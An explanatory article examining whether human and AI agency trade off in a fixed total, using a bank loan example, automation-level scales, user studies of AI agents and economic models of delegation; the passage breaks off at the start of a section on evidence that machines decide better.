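# Allocating agency between humans and AI systems: the zero-sum model of delegation and its limits

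## What is the zero-sum model of human and machine agency?

The zero-sum model of human and machine agency is the view that people and the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use share a fixed amount of agency, so one side can gain agency only if the other loses it. Agency here means the capacity to make choices and carry them out so that they affect what happens. People seldom state this view as a theory, but it shows in how they talk about automation. They say that a firm hands its hiring over to software, or that a driver gives up control to the car, and then discuss only how much control humans should keep. The model matters more now that companies sell AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as web browsers, because these programs make many small decisions that people used to make.

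### The terms, in one loan decision

A woman applies to a bank for a loan to open a bakery. The bank's AI system uses her income, debts and payment history to calculate a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. A loan officer looks at the score and the file, decides, and signs an approval or a refusal. The bank's managers have set a cut-off and expect him to refuse loans below it, though he may depart from it if he can explain why. Her score is slightly below the cut-off, and he refuses the loan.

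Whose agency was at work depends largely on the definition of agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. That definition focuses on the applicant, since the future at stake is hers. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a wider definition, the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, under which even a robot vacuum cleaner might count as an agent. According to Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, the usual definition is the capacity to act intentionally. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, they add that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without having to observe themselves. An officer who can explain his refusal only by saying that the score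 was low does poorly by that standard. The working definition given at the start is loose enough to cover both people and machines, which the zero-sum model requires because it divides agency between them.

Human autonomy is a narrower idea. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, Prunkl describes it as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some relevant sense her own. It has two parts. The person's beliefs and values must be authentic, meaning that they did not come from manipulation, and she must have real options and be able to act on them. The loan refusal takes away an option but doesn't make the applicant's wish to run a bakery any less authentic. Prunkl says that losing options through automated loan decisions can have severe consequences for a person's life.

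System autonomy is a machine's ability to operate without human control or supervision, and it has little in common with this kind of autonomy beyond the name. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision about how far an agent should operate without the user's involvement. The bank's system has some autonomy because it computes scores without supervision. It would have more if the bank stopped requiring the officer's signature, but it would still have no views of its own.

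Control over a process is the ability to steer, stop or correct it. The officer controls what happens to this application but has hardly any control over how the system arrives at a score. He also has the final say, which is the power to settle a particular decision, including by veto.

Delegation means giving another party the task of deciding or acting on one's behalf, with some authority to do so. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such arrangements fail, similarly defines it as the user's transfer of authority to execute a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that dividing a job and handing out the parts is not enough, because delegation also assigns responsibility and therefore accountability for the outcome. The bank delegated the estimate of risk to the system and the decision to the officer. If the officer signs whatever the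 score suggests, he has in practice passed that decision on to the system.

### The formula and its assumptions

Write $h$ for the human share of the agency in a decision and $m$ for the machine's share. The model is then

$$h + m = 1,$$

with neither share below zero. Before the bank bought its system, $h$ was 1 and $m$ was 0. If the system's arrival lifts $m$ to 0.3, the officer is left with 0.7, and if the bank later leans on the score more heavily and $m$ reaches 0.6, he has 0.4. (The numbers are invented; nobody has a meter for this.)

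Strictly speaking, this is a constant-sum model, because the shares above add up to one. In game theory, a game is constant-sum when the players' payoffs add up to the same number whatever happens, as when two people divide a cake, and zero-sum when that number is zero. The popular name "zero-sum" accurately describes changes in the shares, which add up to zero because any rise in $m$ comes with an equal fall in $h$.

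The shares in the formula add up to one whatever the amounts are, because each amount is divided by their sum. Suppose the officer has 8 units of agency and the system has 2, and an upgrade raises the system to 8. The officer's share drops from 0.8 to 0.5, though he still has 8 units. The model is a claim about the world only if it concerns the amounts themselves: $H + M = T$, where $T$ stays constant when work moves between people and machines. If $T$ can change, a drop in the human share is not evidence that human agency has shrunk.

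Stated this way, the model needs four assumptions.

The first assumption is that agency has one dimension, so all the ways of shaping a decision fall on a single scale. Evidence against this would be a case in which the officer gained one kind of control and lost another, with no fact about whether he had more or less overall.

The second assumption is that human and machine agency are the same kind of thing, so they can be added together. Evidence that the officer loses something the system cannot acquire would count against this assumption.

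The third assumption is that the total agency shared by humans and machines is fixed. Any change that left both able to do more than before, or both able to do less, would be evidence against this assumption.

Assumption 4: No part belongs to both. A contribution that the officer and the system could make only jointly would count against it.

Researchers still use a single scale to measure agency. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, grades human agency in five steps, from the AI handling the task alone to complete human involvement. The middle step is an equal partnership that outperforms either party alone. Because an equal partnership can still perform badly, this step adds a second quantity, performance, to a scale meant to measure only how agency is divided.

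People who think about delegating their own tasks seem to have several quantities in mind. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should execute, how closely they should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should hold authority over consequential decisions. These judgments show preferences, but they don't show whether the four can vary independently in working systems. A contrast in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that they can. An agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has the reverse. For example, a scoring program might reject applicants without asking anyone, while an assistant might be able to pull tax records, write to employers and draft contracts but stop for the officer's approval at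 every step. On a single scale, it isn't obvious which of them leaves the officer with less agency. Chai and Railton meet the same difficulty in theory. They list seven capacities that make up agency, including planning, learning and autonomy, and prefer to give each agent a profile rather than a rank. A defender of the model can reply that assigning weights to the capacities turns any profile into one number. That is true, but whether the officer has lost agency may then depend on the weights, and the model doesn't supply any.

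The assumption that humans and machines have the same kind of agency looks weaker still. Prunkl argues that system autonomy only superficially resembles human autonomy, because it doesn't involve forming beliefs or values. Zhang and Varshney distinguish "mechanistic" agency, the bare ability to act, from intentional agency, and think AI can increase a person's mechanistic agency while reducing their intentional agency. In their example, a man sketches a robot and lets an AI tool draw the arm. When someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only answer that the AI rendered it like that. He has produced a drawing with less effort but understands less of what he did, and on their account the tool hasn't gained the understanding he lost, because it has none. Their argument depends on the premise that AI systems lack consciousness and so cannot take part in giving and asking for reasons. A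 reader who doubts that premise, or who thinks one can give reasons without being conscious, will find the example less convincing.

Chai and Railton hold that agency in AI systems can also give capacities to their human users. A driverless taxi, they point out, would be useless if the rider had to specify every action on the route. The car picks the lanes, and a person who cannot drive gets across town alone. Both seem to gain agency, which a fixed total would rule out. The case is harder when the bank's managers make the cut-off binding and the officer loses his discretion. One can say that the system gained it, since its score now settles every application, or that the managers did, since they wrote the rule and can repeal it. If the managers gained it, some humans gained what another human lost, and the human share did not change. Anyone who applies the formula therefore has to say which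 humans $h$ covers, a choice that general talk of "human agency" tends to hide.

Suppose the officer would have approved the loan had the score been higher, and that no refusal takes effect without his signature. The low score and the signature were both necessary for the refusal, and it is not clear how to divide it between the officer and the machine. If the officer's share $h$ and the machine's share $m$ overlap by $b$, counting the overlap only once gives $h + m - b = 1$, so the two shares add up to $1 + b$. The zero-sum model is the special case in which $b$ is zero.

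### The strong and the weak reading

The zero-sum model has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that, because of what agency is, whenever a machine has more of it, some person must have less. The weak version holds that this trade-off occurs only under certain conditions, which its defenders must specify. Prunkl addresses this distinction by asking whether the trade-off between human and system autonomy is "inherent", and answers that it is not, while granting that some systems, used in certain ways, do damage human autonomy.

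The two readings call for different evidence. One clear counterexample refutes the strong reading. The weak reading is compatible with any number of counterexamples from other cases, but it is useful only when someone shows that its conditions hold in the case at hand. The two are easy to confuse, as a remark by Chai and Railton about driverless cars shows. They write that with autonomy comes a reduction of human control or oversight. This is worded as a general law, but the reason they give depends on a condition, that a car must avoid an accident in a split second, with no time to consult anybody. The bank does not face that condition, because a loan decision can wait a few days.

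The strong reading is most plausible when applied to the final say. If the officer can veto the system's verdict on the bakery loan, the system does not have the final say on that loan. This follows from the meaning of "final". But the final say is only one power over one decision. If the bank lets the system settle small loans outright, and the officer spends the time saved on large loans he used to rush, he has given up the final say on the small loans. That does not settle whether he has less agency than before.

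### Who holds the view

Critics are often the ones who call these models zero-sum. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) says that classic models of automation frequently treat machine autonomy and human control as a "zero-sum continuum", and calls this a fallacy. The best-known such model is a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic operation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) wants to replace such one-dimensional scales but concedes that they are "still widely influential". Writers who use zero-sum terms to describe their own views usually claim less than the term strictly implies.

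Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, come fairly close to the zero-sum model. They write that people who adopt AI willingly cede some of their decision-making power to it, and that respect for autonomy then means striking a balance between the power people keep and the power they delegate. The word "balance" suggests that one share grows as the other shrinks. They warn that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy", but they present this only as a risk, and they want every delegation to remain reversible. They also describe AI as a growing resource of agency, "smart agency on tap", which is hard to reconcile with a fixed total.

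The word "transfer" goes further, at least on its face. Prunkl reports that Bayouth, Nourbakhsh and Thorpe (1997), in *A Hybrid Human-Computer Autonomous Vehicle Architecture*, speak of a potential "transfer" of human autonomy to autonomous systems. The phrase, as Prunkl reports it, does not settle whether people lose the autonomy they transfer, as they would with money, or keep it, as they would with a recipe they shared. A paper on vehicle architecture is also an unlikely source for a theory of agency. More recent writers often use "transfer" for something narrower. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, describes a progressive transfer of decision authority from human actors to artificial agents. This claim is plausible because a firm can move the authority to place an order from one desk to another, but it does not imply anything about agency in general.

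The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gave the plainest recent statement of the zero-sum model in an article on the ideas of Michael Schrage, a lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management. It wrote that every delegated decision "transfers a small amount of human agency—not just work—to a machine". This is the initiative's paraphrase, and Schrage's working paper is more careful. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage (2026) writes that every delegated action "reinforces some human capacities and erodes others", which allows for human gains, and that agents may enlarge people or erode them. Near the end he adds, "The choice is not between human and machine." He defines agency as the capacity to revise one's own commitments, which a person can lose without any machine acquiring it.

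Schrage's running example is a chief financial officer who clears seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, with the final say on all of them. If she revised only one, Schrage notes, she deferred about 94% of the time, and that figure could describe either an expert who rightly trusts a well-tuned agent or a tired person who has stopped paying attention. Using 94% as the machine's share in the formula would therefore give the expert and the tired executive the same 6% share.

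## Is automation a single scale running from human to machine?

The ten-level scale that critics blame for zero-sum thinking grew out of an older question about which jobs to give to people and which to machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that listed what each did better. People were better at noticing faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once.

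Fitts's list has a human column and a machine column with nothing between them, so it is not a scale. But it suggests a simple rule of giving each task to whichever side does it better. If a job is a fixed set of tasks and each goes wholly to one side, the machine's share is the fraction of tasks in its column, and every task added there is taken from the human column. Under this rule, the human share can only shrink as machines improve. Some tasks have moved since 1951, such as recalling facts from a large store, which software now does better than most people.

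### The ten levels

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) put degrees between the two columns, using a scale of ten ranks called levels of automation. They were studying the remote control of underwater machines, according to a short history of such scales in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk. The table below takes the version of the scale that Shneiderman reprints and applies it to the bank and its loan officer.

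| Level | What the bank's system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the officer works alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options: approve, refuse, offer a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the officer approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the officer vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always tells the officer |
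| 8 | Carries it out and tells the officer only if he asks |
| 9 | Carries it out and tells the officer only if the system so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the officer |

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most to the officer. At level 5 nothing happens until he acts, but at level 6 the refusal goes out unless he vetoes it before the time runs out, which he can't do if he is at lunch.

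The ranks are not steps along one line, because they measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the system shows, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if the officer does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 only in what he learns after the system has acted. A bank could easily combine these in a way that fits no level on the scale. Suppose its system settles small loans by itself, reports each one, and lets the officer reverse any of them within a week. The system acts without asking, as at level 7, yet a week to reverse a loan may give him more power over it than a two-minute veto at level 6.

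Sheridan himself seems to have been uneasy about the scale's success. In 2000 he wrote that the published descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman quotes this remark along with a harsher one from the US Defense Science Board, which in 2012 called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

### Four stages and six driving levels

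*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation rather than one.

Suppose the bank scores 9 for acquiring information, 9 for analysis, 4 for the decision and 2 for carrying it out. Suppose a rival bank scores 2, 2, 1 and 9, because its officers read the tax records and judge the risk themselves, but software draws up the contract and transfers the money once they enter a decision. One bank is clearly more automated than another if it scores at least as high at every stage and higher at at least one, but neither bank does. As with Chai and Railton's profiles of agency, any ranking depends on the weight given to each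 stage, and a manager who fears wrong refusals will choose different weights from one who wants to reduce paperwork.

This is a problem for the single scale, but it is compatible with most of the zero-sum model. The trade-off could hold at each stage separately, so that $h_i + m_i = 1$ for each stage $i$ from 1 to 4. The model would then have four dimensions instead of one, and the machine could still gain at any stage only at the person's expense. Shneiderman accepts that the stages refine the levels, but he thinks the underlying message is still that full automation is the goal.

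The best-known scale today is probably the one for cars, from the engineering body SAE International. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car takes over one function, such as steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver may stop watching under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car needs no driver within certain areas and conditions. Level 5 removes those limits.

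*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the SAE levels as proof that a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice. The levels do define the driver's job, but they are a poor guide to how much driving she has given up. Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in who watches the road, and levels 4 and 5 differ in where the car can drive itself. A level 4 taxi confined to a few city blocks may replace less human driving than a level 2 system that its owner uses on every motorway. Shneiderman separately objects that SAE built an "unnecessary trade-off" between automation and human control into the levels.

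### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman proposes to measure human control and automation separately. Let $c$ be the person's control and $a$ the degree of automation, both between 0 and 1. The single scale puts every design on the line $c = 1 - a$. Shneiderman's claim is that designs can lie anywhere in the square. (Engineers who average a person's steering command with a machine's do set one dial between the two, but that is a formula for combining commands, not a theory of control.)

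He gives examples for each corner. Piano playing has high human control and low automation, and people want it that way because they enjoy getting better at it. An airbag has high automation and leaves the driver no control. A mousetrap has little automation or human control. A phone camera has a lot of both, since it sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer frames the picture, zooms, picks a mode and sees the result before pressing the button. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can correct it by tapping the screen.

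His example of pain relief after surgery is more useful because it places a single job in all four corners. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control for the patient. A more automated pump varies the dose by time of day and by readings from body sensors, but the sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels, and she has no say. A third design gives her a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses so that she can't overdose. The fourth keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose suitable doses, and explains to her why the machine limits them. This design automates more than the third, and the patient has at least as much control over her pain relief.

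A defender of the single scale can reply that the photographer used to set the aperture and now the camera does. He has lost control of the aperture, but perhaps not of the picture, since more of his pictures may now come out as he intended. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, separate the two by calling the intentional initiation of an action "agency" and the concrete means of carrying it out "control". In their terms, the camera takes over some control and the photographer keeps his agency. Shneiderman uses "control" for both, which makes it easier for him to place the camera at the top of his chart.

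He also has no units for either axis, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research. So the camera's position in the chart is his judgment. His placement is sensible, but a critic who thinks camera software restricts photographers could place the camera lower and not be proved wrong.

Shneiderman places the Boeing 737 MAX beyond the useful end of the automation axis, which he calls excessive automation. The aircraft had software named MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wings to the airflow. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots were not trained to override it. These details fit his two axes better than the label "excessive automation"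 does. Boeing could have given the pilots more control without making the software less automatic, by describing it in the manual and training them to override it.

He also warns against excessive human control. Aircraft, for example, have a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear detects the ground.

### When there is no time to intervene

The two axes are not fully independent. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, but a person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react, so no button or display could let the driver control whether it inflates during a crash. When an action must finish before a person can respond, she has almost no control over it while it happens, and a design cannot combine high automation with high human control.

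Shneiderman concedes that for airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons, "there is no time for human intervention or control". He says designers should often, but not always, aim for both high control and high automation. For fast actions, he relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. These are forms of human control, but it is mostly engineers who exercise them, before or after the event, and they don't give a driver control during it.

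### Work that automation creates

Both the single scale and Shneiderman's square describe how much of a job the machine does, as if the job stayed the same. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that a machine can't take over one task from a person and leave everything else as it was. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) A new machine creates new work for people, who have to set it up, watch it, figure out what it is doing and step in when it goes wrong.

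Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and colleagues (2013) count the same idea among *The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, along with the belief that autonomy has only one dimension. They separate a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom from outside control, and a machine can have either without much of the other. For example, a robot that nobody supervises but that gets stuck on every kerb is free from outside control but can't manage without help. Shneiderman adds a common complaint among critics of autonomy, that people who are unsure what autonomous computers will do spend more effort monitoring them and often perform worse as a result.

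Suppose the loan officer had ten tasks and the system takes over four, leaving him with 60% of the work. If he now also has to check the incoming data, explain scores to applicants and handle appeals, he does nine tasks out of thirteen, or 69%. The total was not fixed, so the machine gained four tasks while he lost only one. The task count doesn't show whether he kept most of his agency, because checking data feeds all day may leave him with less say over loans than before.

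### The return of scales for AI agents

Despite half a century of criticism, researchers returned to numbered levels when AI agents arrived. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests for such agents, shows that the new scales rank different things. Some rank how well the agent performs, some the role it plays, and some the role left to the user. The same label can therefore mean different things. For example, "consultant" is level 2 on one scale, where a person consults the AI, but level 3 on a scale of user roles, where the AI consults the person.

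The scale of user roles comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. The paper describes one agent at different levels, with the same model, tools and request. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and has the agent suggest search terms or summarise a report when she wants it. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis for herself and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant, who can comment, request changes and pause the agent but may have no way to take over. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts the scale, describes the user at the last two levels as an approver, who gives approval only in specified risky situations, and an observer, who can only monitor.

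Because the agent's abilities stay the same throughout, the example shows that a more capable agent does not have to be more autonomous. It isn't evidence about the trade-off itself, because Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how little the design involves the user. They call involvement "multifaceted", and their levels support this description. A user who moves from collaborator to consultant can no longer seize the controls but can still pause the agent.

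Shao, Zope, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, approached the question from the human side with their Human Agency Scale. Like the scale in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, it has five steps with an equal partnership in the middle. They used it to grade 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports that workers most often preferred the equal partnership, and that for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary. So how much people want to hand over doesn't depend only on what machines can do. But on a single scale, "equal partnership" is ambiguous. A worker who chose it might want to do half the work, or might want the AI to do nearly all of it and ask her before anything goes out.

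### Do people want one thing or several?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* separates those two wishes. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen task per area, which gave 2,601 ratings. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to all (4). They also rated how much they and the AI would need to collaborate on the task, and how far the AI should lead if they worked as a team.

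People who saw more need for collaboration did not want less automation, although they would be expected to if automation and human involvement were opposite ends of one scale. With trust, AI leadership, area of life and other factors held constant, a one-step increase in the perceived need for collaboration went with a change of only 0.012 points in desired automation (p = .554). The 95% confidence interval, −0.028 to 0.051, is narrow enough to make any sizeable trade-off unlikely, at least in this sample and this model.

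Desired AI leadership fit the single scale's prediction better. People who want the AI to do more also tend to want it to lead more. Each additional step of desired leadership was associated with 0.200 points more automation (interval 0.140 to 0.260). This link is weak, though, and trust in the AI had more than twice the effect, at 0.473 points per step. These estimates use the 2,366 ratings with complete data, from 263 people. A simpler model using all 2,601 ratings gave the same pattern.

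The collaboration result is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. Wheeler and colleagues call the measure "desired collaboration", but respondents rated how much collaboration a task would need to be completed successfully, and a person can think a task needs her help while wishing it didn't. The model also held desired leadership constant. If leadership measures the same single scale, this left little for collaboration to explain. The averages for each area are mixed. Mental health had the highest rating for collaboration and the lowest for automation, as expected if the two trade off, but learning was high on both.

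The respondents also described in their own words how they would want the AI to do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 25.6% asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues see in these answers a preference for "bounded autonomy", meaning that the AI does much of the work while people keep oversight or the final say. The overlap supports the idea that people want the AI to do much of the work. There is less evidence that they want to keep control, because only 8.8% of answers explicitly kept review, approval or a veto for the person, though the other respondents may have taken this for granted.

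These results are stated preferences about hypothetical agents, and people may want something different after a real agent makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. About 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 54% used language models at least daily.

### What experienced users do

Records of actual use avoid the first problem but not the second. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, users had to approve each of the agent's actions by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%.

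Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the change doesn't fit a single scale on which control simply shifts from human to machine. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted on 5% of turns and experienced users on around 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction. Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. A beginner who checks every step in advance seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong.

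The explanation is plausible, but the data do not prove it. As Anthropic notes, experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would call for more human input anyway, and part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default they disliked. Software is also unusually easy to test, so this kind of supervision may spread more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The figures also do not show that users kept as much control as before. Users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and nobody knows how many of those they were watching. The figures do show that the approval setting alone is not an adequate measure of human control. This matters for laws that require human oversight. Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, though it sells the agent and so has an interest in the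 answer.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

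Any single figure for the human share therefore depends on the mix of planning and execution decisions. With those averages, the user would make 7.5 of 25 decisions (30%) in a session with 5 planning and 20 execution decisions, but 15 of 25 (60%) if those numbers were reversed, even though her share of each kind would be the same. The count also gives choosing what to build the same weight as choosing a file, which few users would accept. And the percentages are estimates, since a model classified the decisions and two human readers might classify them differently.

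Users also seem to treat the two kinds of decision differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of its plans. They had the final say in both cases, but they rejected plans about thirteen times as often. Most of the individual requests were probably routine, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking by reflex, though it was arguing for a new product setting at the time. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans have by default sent each action to an automated check instead of the user, and the check blocks actions it classes as risky. On the ten-level scale that is a step toward the machine, even though the added automation is there to restrain the agent.

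## What are the arguments for delegating decisions to AI?

There are four main arguments for delegating a decision to AI: the system decides better than the person would, it decides more consistently, it frees the person's attention for choices that matter more to them, and it gives them decisions or services they could not otherwise get. Only the first requires the system to decide better than the person. A manager, for example, can sensibly hand work to an assistant who is worse at it if her time is worth more elsewhere.

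### A rule for when to delegate

The argument from accuracy goes as follows.

Premise 1: The system's decision would be better than the person's own, judged by what she wants.

Premise 2: Nothing else she would lose by delegating outweighs the improvement.

Conclusion: She should delegate the decision.

The first premise needs care, because a system can have better information than the person and still serve a slightly different aim. Economists weigh the better information against the difference in aims using a simple rule that grew out of Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s and 1980s. In their terms, the principal is the person who holds the decision, and the agent is the party she may delegate it to.

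Suppose a bank manager must choose the size of each small-business loan. The right size is equally likely to be anything between £20,000 and £80,000, and she can't tell what it is. An AI system can, but its vendor earns a commission on the amount lent and has tuned it to lend somewhat too much. Let $\theta$ be the right size, measured from the midpoint of £50,000 in units of £30,000, so that it runs from −1 to 1. If the bank lends $a$ on the same scale, its loss is

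$$(a-\theta)^2,$$

so an error twice as large costs four times as much.

If the manager decides alone, the best she can do is lend £50,000 to everyone. Her average loss is then the variance of $\theta$, written $\sigma^2$. If the system decides, it lends $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias, and the loss is always $b^2$. She should therefore delegate when

$$b^2 < \sigma^2.$$

When every value in an interval is equally likely, the variance is the square of the interval's length, divided by 12. Here the variance is 4/12, or 1/3, and its square root is about 0.58. So the manager should delegate as long as the system lends less than about £17,300 too much.

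The rule allows so much bias only because it compares the system with someone who knows nothing about the borrower. A loan officer who reads the file may make much smaller errors. If his squared error averages 0.03, a system with a bias of 0.2 (£6,000 per loan) should not replace him, since its loss is 0.04. If the system also makes random errors with variance $v$, its loss rises to $b^2 + v$, and the bank should compare that with the average squared error of whoever would decide instead.

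*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for the agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

### Delegation or advice

Advice can be worse than delegation, even though the manager can always ignore bad advice. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, explains why, using the example of an investor and a financial adviser on commission. If the investor took every recommendation at face value, the adviser would exaggerate. She knows this and discounts what he says, he expects her to do so, and in the end she can believe only vague advice.

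In the bank's case, with a bias of 0.2, the system can credibly report only whether the right loan is below or above £38,000. The manager then lends the midpoint of the reported range, £29,000 or £59,000. When the right loan is exactly £38,000, the vendor would like the bank to lend £44,000. That is £15,000 from both amounts, so the vendor gains nothing by misreporting.

The table applies Ottaviani's formulas to the bank. The typical error is the square root of the average loss, converted into pounds.

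| Arrangement | Average loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides alone | 0.333 | £17,300 |
| Manager decides on the system's advice | 0.123 | £10,500 |
| System decides | 0.040 | £6,000 |
| System decides, up to a cap of £74,000 | 0.035 | £5,600 |

The cap is Holmström's solution. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates his result that the principal in his model needs to rule out only the highest decisions. Once the system's bias reaches 0.5, the manager can learn nothing from its reports, but letting it decide is still better than deciding alone up to a bias of 0.58.

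This ranking assumes that the vendor adapts to what the manager does. If the bias were fixed and she knew its size, she could subtract £6,000 from every recommendation and lend the right amount. Some AI systems probably have a bias closer to this fixed kind. The ranking can also change when the expert chooses what to investigate. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2016) find that an expert with full authority learns only what is useful to himself, while one who must persuade a decision-maker also learns what is useful to her.

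Advice works better in experiments than the standard theory predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had laboratory participants play managers and better-informed workers choosing among three projects. Both sides wanted the same project in three of the four possible situations, and their interests clashed in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests clashed. Managers often kept the decision and relied on advice, and closer alignment did not make them significantly more likely to delegate. Only the worker knew whether a conflict existed, which is one of the conditions under which Dessein's result can fail. Many AI users similarly can't tell when a recommendation departs from their interests.

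Dessein found that keeping a veto usually lowers the principal's expected payoff unless her interests and the agent's are in extreme conflict. An agent who expects a veto has reason to propose what she will accept instead of what his information supports. If that is right, a manager can sometimes get more of what she wants by giving up the final say.

### When the principal knows less

The manager in the example knows how the right loan sizes vary. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and wants to minimise her worst possible loss. If she uses a fixed rule, she should let the system choose any amount in the range when its bias is at most 1 on the bank's scale (£30,000), and otherwise keep the decision. A cap doesn't improve her worst case, because any fixed rule that responds to the system's information leaves some loan on which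 she suffers the full bias.

She can do better by randomising. The best rule always allows a low default loan, always forbids slightly larger ones, and allows a range of much larger ones with limits set at random. Forbidding slightly larger loans stops a system tuned to lend too much from raising every small loan a little, so it lends more than the default only when the right loan is much larger.

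The bias is usually uncertain as well, and a user may want to delegate many kinds of decision at once. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the requirements for delegating every decision are very demanding, and much stricter than those for delegating one kind. Under their assumptions, a rational person should let an AI system take every decision only if learning its beliefs and values would lead her to share its preferences among all the options.

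In their example, a woman thinks the chance of rain is 50% and may have to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. An agent puts the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she is sure that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. If the ticket costs 50p, he buys it only when it will rain, so she should let him choose. If it costs 90p, he never buys it, although she would if she knew he had said 60%. She disagrees with him about the 90p ticket but loses nothing by delegating, because she wouldn't have bought it on her own either.

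### Evidence that machines decide better

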